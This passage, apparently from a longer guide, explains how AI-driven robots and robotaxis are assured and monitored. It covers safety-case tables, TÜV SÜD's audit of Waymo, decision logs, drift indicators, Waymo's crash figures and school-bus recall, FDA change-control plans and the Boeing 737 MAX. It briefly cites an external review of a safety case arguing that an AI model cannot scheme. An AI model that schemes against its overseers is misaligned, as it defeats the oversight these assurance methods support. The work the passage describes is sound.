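| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner registers anyone within 1.7 m | Scanner's safety certificate, 300 trials with standing and kneeling dummies | It can miss somebody leaning out from a ladder |
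| The robot reacts and stops within 0.525 m | 300 emergency stops with a full load on the worst permitted floor | The floor may be wetter than the wheels have yet detected |
| People approach at no more than 1.6 m/s | Standard assumption in ISO/TS 15066, site rule against running | A worker running at 3 m/s needs about 2.5 m |
| The AI models cannot override the stop | Proof for the switch, inspection of the wiring | Somebody could change the locked settings |

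Setting out the argument in a table makes it easier to see that the first line wrongly uses the stopping distance for a robot without a load, instead of the 2.1 metres needed when it carries a bin. Some of the evidence is also modest. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 clean stops only show that the robot exceeds its stopping distance less than 1% of the time.

### Confirmation bias

The third column addresses a common criticism. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She prefers that they look for ways it could be dangerous, as analysts do in STPA.

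The standard example is the Nimrod, whose safety case started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that his review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". A hazard can also be harder to see in a long document than in a short one. *DesCert* (2022) says the Nimrod's safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and ignition sources apart outside the engines' combustion chambers.

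Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a bold statement. Those accident rates are weak evidence against safety cases, since offshore drilling is dangerous under any kind of regulation.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who research safety cases, accept in *Safety Cases* that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but reject the objection that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development. They also concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They think the same is true of most safety activities, so it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

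One response is to make the search for objections part of the work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a method in which writers record every reason they can find why a claim might be false, with their answer to each. They can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. For the warehouse robot, the integrator could give an engineer from another project a week to argue that it will injure somebody in its first year. *Assurance 2.0* also describes competent outside reviewers as a good defence, but notes that they are usually brought in only occasionally and late.

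There is some evidence that outside review finds problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers spent about four person-months on a safety case for an AI model and found substantial new problems with its scope and argument. They could do this only because Google DeepMind had published the case.

### Waymo's audits

Waymo has had outsiders examine its safety case, but much less of the detail is public. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months. For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policy documents on how staff create claims, identify evidence and manage the process, and interviewed staff to see whether they followed these policies. For remote assistance, they examined training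 and practice and spent several days on site.

TÜV SÜD compared both programmes with best practices from the AVSC, an industry consortium, and also compared the safety case programme with the international standard ISO 15026-2. Waymo says both programmes followed the guidance, but its published summary does not list any faults the auditors found. The Verge Today reports that when Waymo published its method for building safety cases in 2023, a spokesperson said companies typically share actual safety cases with regulators because the cases often contain sensitive information.

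The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has a procedure and that its staff follow it, but Waymo describes it as covering how the company manages its safety case, not whether each claim about the cars is true. Haddon-Cave lists "audits of process only" among the failings of the military's safety cases. An earlier TÜV SÜD review of how Waymo works with emergency services included some tests of the cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that the auditors confirmed on a closed course that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle accident scenes.

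About a month after the 2025 announcement, the power cut in San Francisco caused the backlog of requests to Waymo's remote staff. Waymo's summary mentions training and daily operations but no test of a sudden surge. The backlog doesn't show that the auditors made a mistake, because a company can follow an industry guide fully even when the guide omits the situation that causes trouble. A buyer should therefore ask what an audit covered and what faults it found, as well as its result.

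### A proposal for three layers

Waymo's safety case concerns one company's cars. *ARC*, a September 2026 preprint from the company Wybe Labs, proposes a general scheme for robots, which its authors call Autonomous Robotics Compliance. It has three layers:

| Layer | What it tests | Who would judge | Tried so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV-Agentic | Whether the AI model respects physical safety limits | AI laboratory or benchmark consortium | Google DeepMind has used it on its own models |
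| CRAB | Whether the complete robot has eight abilities, such as planning and recognising when it should not act | Independent accredited body | No real assessment reported, scoring method unfinished |
| LEA | Whether one robot may do one type of task at one site | Site operator and a named responsible person | No real authorization reported, thresholds unvalidated |

The second layer would test situations such as a care-home resident asking a robot for insulin. The robot should decline, call a nurse and record the request, without upsetting the resident. In the preprint's main example, a robot that delivers meals scores 920 for keeping to its limits but only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750. It therefore gets only conditional approval, despite a weighted average of 857. Separate minimum scores are sensible because an average alone would hide the weakness.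 But the scores are invented for illustration, and Wybe Labs has not fully specified how assessors would assign scores in practice.

The third layer is the closest to decision authority. A permission applies to a particular robot, task and site, so a good record in a care home would not entitle the robot to work in a private house. The drawback is that the site operator, who wants the work done, helps to judge its own robot.

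Checking the proposed thresholds also takes more data than *ARC* requires. To earn more autonomy in the care home, the robot has to work for at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. Even with no interventions, the $3/n$ rule only shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. If interventions occur at random, a robot with a true rate of 0.75 per 100 hours would still pass about 20% of the time. Showing a rate below 0.25 with the same confidence would take 1,200 hours without an intervention.

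*ARC* describes itself as a proposal for testing and comment, and its thresholds as informed suggestions. In a small first trial, the warehouse could give its robot a provisional permission for one aisle, count the supervised hours and interventions, and have someone from outside the company check the log.

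## How is it checked in use and after updates?

An outsider who checks the log of the robot's one-aisle trial can find only what somebody chose to record. If the log lists only completed jobs and stops, they can count the stops but can't tell whether the AI model detected the worker or only the safety scanner did.

### Reconstructing a decision

Stanford Law School suggests keeping the sensor readings, the software versions, the action the model proposed, the safety layer's decision, the command that reached the motors, any intervention and what the machine then did. One stop by the warehouse robot, again invented, might produce this entry:

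| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 14:03:07.2, aisle 4 |
| Conditions | 131 lux, wheel slip 1%, no load |
| Sensed state | Scanner: person at 1.6 m. Camera: nobody |
| Proposed action | Continue to aisle 9 at 1.5 m/s |
| Rule applied | Separation of 1.7 m at this speed |
| Override | Stop command from the safety envelope |
| Result | At rest after 0.51 m |
| Approval | None required |
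| Versions | Planner, VLA, safety settings, site map, authority table |

The entry for the sensed state shows that the camera software missed a person 1.6 metres away, even though the robot appeared to behave well. The next person the software misses may be leaning out from a ladder, above the scanner's plane, where the scanner can't detect them. The recorded versions have to include the settings and the authority table, because raising the retry limit from two to five changes the robot's behaviour without changing its code.

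Video takes up the most space. Two cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second fill 72 gigabytes in a 16-hour day. The integrator can save space by keeping only the half-minute around each stop or bump, but that footage would miss violations that caused neither. Also keeping a few randomly chosen minutes from each shift would give a reviewer a chance of finding one.

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires machines to log the safety software versions uploaded to them and keep that record for five years. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data for a year on the decisions their software-based safety systems make.

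### Signs that a limit is wearing thin

A log is also useful when nothing has gone wrong, because small changes can give warning of an accident. The deployer can track four rates per 100 hours of operation:

| Indicator | What a rise can mean | What a fall can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exits from the ODD | Lamps are failing, or the site has changed | Somebody loosened a threshold |
| Interventions by the safety envelope | The model has got worse, or more people use the aisles | The scanner misses people, or somebody shortened the distance |
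| Help requests that people refuse or ignore | The planner proposes worse actions, or the supervisor is overloaded | The supervisor approves everything |
| Near misses | Margins are shrinking | Workers have stopped reporting them |

A fall isn't automatically good news, so someone has to look for the cause of a change in either direction.

Some changes in an indicator happen by chance. Suppose the envelope normally intervenes 4 times per 100 hours, so about 4.8 interventions are expected in a 120-hour week, but one such week has 11. If interventions occur independently, 11 or more would happen by chance in about 1% of weeks, so the result is worth investigating. But a deployer who checks four indicators weekly for a year and investigates every result this unusual will have about two false alarms.

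Near misses need a definition, or people will count only the ones that frightened them. The robot can measure its margin: its actual distance from a person minus the distance required at that speed. If the smallest margin each week falls from 40 centimetres to 35, 22 and then 12, the robot has broken no rule, but the deployer has good reason to find out why the margin is shrinking before the fifth week.

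### Waymo's crash record

The best public field evidence on self-driving vehicles comes from Waymo, which compares its robotaxis with human drivers. By June 2026, its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The human rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts every crash in which one of its moving cars makes contact, regardless of fault. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation that uses those counts and treats the human rate as exact.

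| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

The intervals account for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison. The most debatable step is a correction for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which a federal study estimated at 32% of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk people and people in old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for recent car models,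 almost the same as the 92% reduction relative to all cars. These checks make it unlikely that such mistakes explain the whole difference, although Waymo's staff helped design the comparisons.

The record provides less evidence about deaths. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no fatal crashes. Waymo considers its mileage too small to analyse deaths separately. Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" in the most serious category if it can't obtain a police report in time, which could matter when the count is only three.

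The total pools all software releases since the service began. Over 20 million miles, a new release would have about 13 injury crashes at the usual rate, or about 20 if it were 50% more dangerous. Even a release that was no worse would have 20 or more about 5% of the time by chance, so crash data alone might not reveal a bad release until it had driven much further.

Crash figures also omit harm that doesn't involve a collision. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin and notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report.

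A collision may be counted in the figures without showing whether the car followed the rules. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, whereas an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Even if the car reacted faster than a human would have, it could have been going too fast beforehand. Federal investigators are examining whether it drove as it should near a school at drop-off time.

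### The school bus recall

In the United States, drivers usually have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. From September 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on too early. None of them hit anybody, so these violations would not have affected the crash figures.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' rule to stay stopped for a school bus could conflict with their rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. The two rules had coexisted until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, so the car moved.

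Neither rule had changed, which makes this kind of fault difficult to anticipate. A team that repeated only the prediction tests could have found the new software better than the old. To catch the fault, the team would have had to test the whole car at a stopped bus, long enough to see whether the car stayed there.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Release containing the fault |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs it widely |
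| September 22 | First known violation, found through field monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in violations and find the cause |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |

Monitoring worked here, but eight weeks passed between the first known violation and the end of the update, and police issued 12 citations in that time. On November 24, a week after the update, Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district's bus cameras gave it an independent record. The warehouse could similarly compare the robot's log with footage from fixed cameras in a few aisles.

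The update did not end the violations. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more in Austin by late January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes one of them, on January 12, based on the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. The car stopped and asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the order of the two rules could not prevent that error, because the specification let a remote worker overrule the car's reading of a signal.

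On November 6, 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. However, the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, and nearly a year has passed since. Outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many incidents there were and how many school buses the cars encountered. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

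Waymo also says its cars do better around school buses than humans, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. In the January 12 case, five other vehicles passed the bus too. The claim may be true, but checking it requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered school buses. Even a lower violation rate wouldn't show that the cars always follow school bus rules.

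### Change control

Waymo's fault came with an update, but companies also use updates to fix faults. Change control is the procedure for deciding which changes a company may make, what it must test first and who must agree. It is meant to ensure that the safety evidence applies to the version in use. According to Automation World's *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust*, a safety assessment covers one product under specified conditions and doesn't automatically cover later versions.

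The US Food and Drug Administration has the most detailed scheme for AI. Normally, a maker needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the agency reviews future changes together with the original device, and the maker can later make them without asking again. The guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2024), gives the plan three parts:

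- **Description of modifications.** A short list of specific changes. The maker states whether each happens automatically or by hand, how often, and whether every device gets the same version.
- **Modification protocol.** How the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install it, with the pass marks set beforehand.
- **Impact assessment.** The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the tests keep the risks under control.

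Changes suitable for a plan include retraining a model on more data of the same kind, accepting images from a new make of scanner, and improving the device for a particular group within the patients it already covers. A plan can't change the device's intended use and normally can't change its indications.

The maker has to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing it with the original prevents a slow decline. If each update may be 1% worse than the last, ten updates could make the device almost 10% worse even though each one passed. The test data must also stay separate from the training data, or the model could score well because it was trained on the answers.

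A significant change that isn't in the plan needs a new review. A planned change also needs one in most cases if the maker carries it out differently, for instance with other tests. If retraining fails to reach the pass mark, the maker generally can't lower the mark without a review, because that changes the plan. A maker that ignores its plan risks having its devices seized. The guidance is not binding. FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the three parts.

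A warehouse has no such regulator, but the integrator could write a similar plan for the example robot:

| Change | In the plan? | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the VLA for a fifth type of bin | Yes | 3,000 lifts without a drop, then repeat the tests for the other four |
| Replace the camera with a newer model | Yes | Repeat the tests at 119 and 121 lux and with people in view |
| Allow five retries per grasp instead of two | No | New tests on leaning stacks, new entry in the authority table |
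| Raise the top speed to 2 m/s | No | New hazard analysis and a new separation distance |

The last change raises the required separation without a load from 1.7 to about 2.3 metres, even though it looks small. The blind corners, the slow zones and the time available for a supervisor to answer would all need checking again.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act reaches a similar result. The provider of a high-risk system must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count, which gives providers a reason to write something like the American plan. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the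 plan before the device goes on sale, while many providers under the AI Act assess their own systems.

The Machinery Regulation matters more for the warehouse robot, and it uses the same phrase more narrowly. There the phrase covers only unplanned changes that give whoever makes them a manufacturer's duties. A software change can count, but only if it requires certain new protective measures, such as guards that involve altering the safety controls. Raising the robot's top speed could count, because the scanner's safety settings would have to change. Raising the number of retries probably wouldn't, even if it made a stack more likely to fall. An integrator that retested only after legally substantial modifications would miss some changes to the robot's decision authority.

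### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing expanded the authority of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) during development without fully reassessing the system. MCAS was conventional automation with no learned parts. When the aircraft's nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

Official investigations of the crashes describe how Boeing expanded the authority of MCAS. At first the system was meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees, and only if sensors registered both a steep angle and a high g-force. After test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the same movement has less effect, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, which meant that one faulty angle sensor could set off the system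 in ordinary flight. MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total movement.

Boeing did not rerun its safety assessments on the updated software, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The company had assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within 4 seconds, which helped put the failure in a less severe category. But one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Aviation Week quotes a 2020 House Transportation Committee report, which found that Boeing staff did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration about this.

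Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated the MCAS flight-control system. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that 346 people died and that the House committee mainly criticised poor technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and weak oversight by the FAA. The FAA's own review (2022) treats the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and the system's authority over the tail as separate safety issues. The redesigned system compares two sensors, acts only once per event and leaves pilots able to control pitch with the control column alone.

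Relying on the pilots may have been defensible with a 0.6-degree limit and two conditions, but that argument did not hold for 2.5 degrees and one sensor. To avoid relying on outdated analyses, a company can record which analyses depend on each limit in its authority table, so that anyone who changes a limit knows what to redo. For the robot's retry limit, the list would include the tests on leaning stacks and the estimate of how many questions reach the supervisor.

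### Machines that keep learning

In all these cases, people decided to make a change and could have tested the result first. A machine that learns while in use changes without anyone deciding each time, which affects how far people can rely on earlier evidence about it.

With a frozen model, the developer collects data from the field, trains a new version elsewhere and releases it in stages. The new version can first run in shadow mode, where it proposes actions while the old version controls the robot, and reviewers compare the two. Shadow mode can't test how people react to the new version's movements, so the developer next tries it on a few robots in real use, with a way to go back to the old version.

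Under the $3/n$ rule, that stage needs roughly 600 robot-hours for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears about once in 200 hours. One robot working 16 hours a day would take more than five weeks, and five robots would take about a week. More robots would find the fault sooner but expose more workers to it, so the deployer might begin with one robot in an aisle without people.

A model that adapts continuously could learn to handle a new type of bin the same night, instead of waiting months for a release. But it may also learn to enter a closed aisle because a worker keeps waving it through. If it updates every night after 960 lifts, a day without drops shows only that that day's version drops fewer than about 1 bin in 320. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 lifts, and the model would change 31 times before reaching that number. If each of twenty robots learns separately,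 the warehouse soon has twenty different models, and evidence from one robot no longer applies directly to the others.

FDA guidance covers devices that range from mostly locked to continuously adapting, and suggests that makers set boundaries on what automatic updates may do. As with the safety envelope, testers can then examine the boundary instead of each version, provided that the worst behaviour it allows is acceptable. For example, the robot could adjust its grip on a bin every night within a fixed limit on force. Its person detection should change only in tested releases, because no such limit would make it safe to miss a person.

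Test results can stop applying even when the model hasn't changed. If a warehouse switches to transparent bins or installs brighter lamps, the old tests no longer match the conditions the equipment works in. The deployer therefore has to record changes to the site as well as software versions, and repeat the tests that either kind of change affects.
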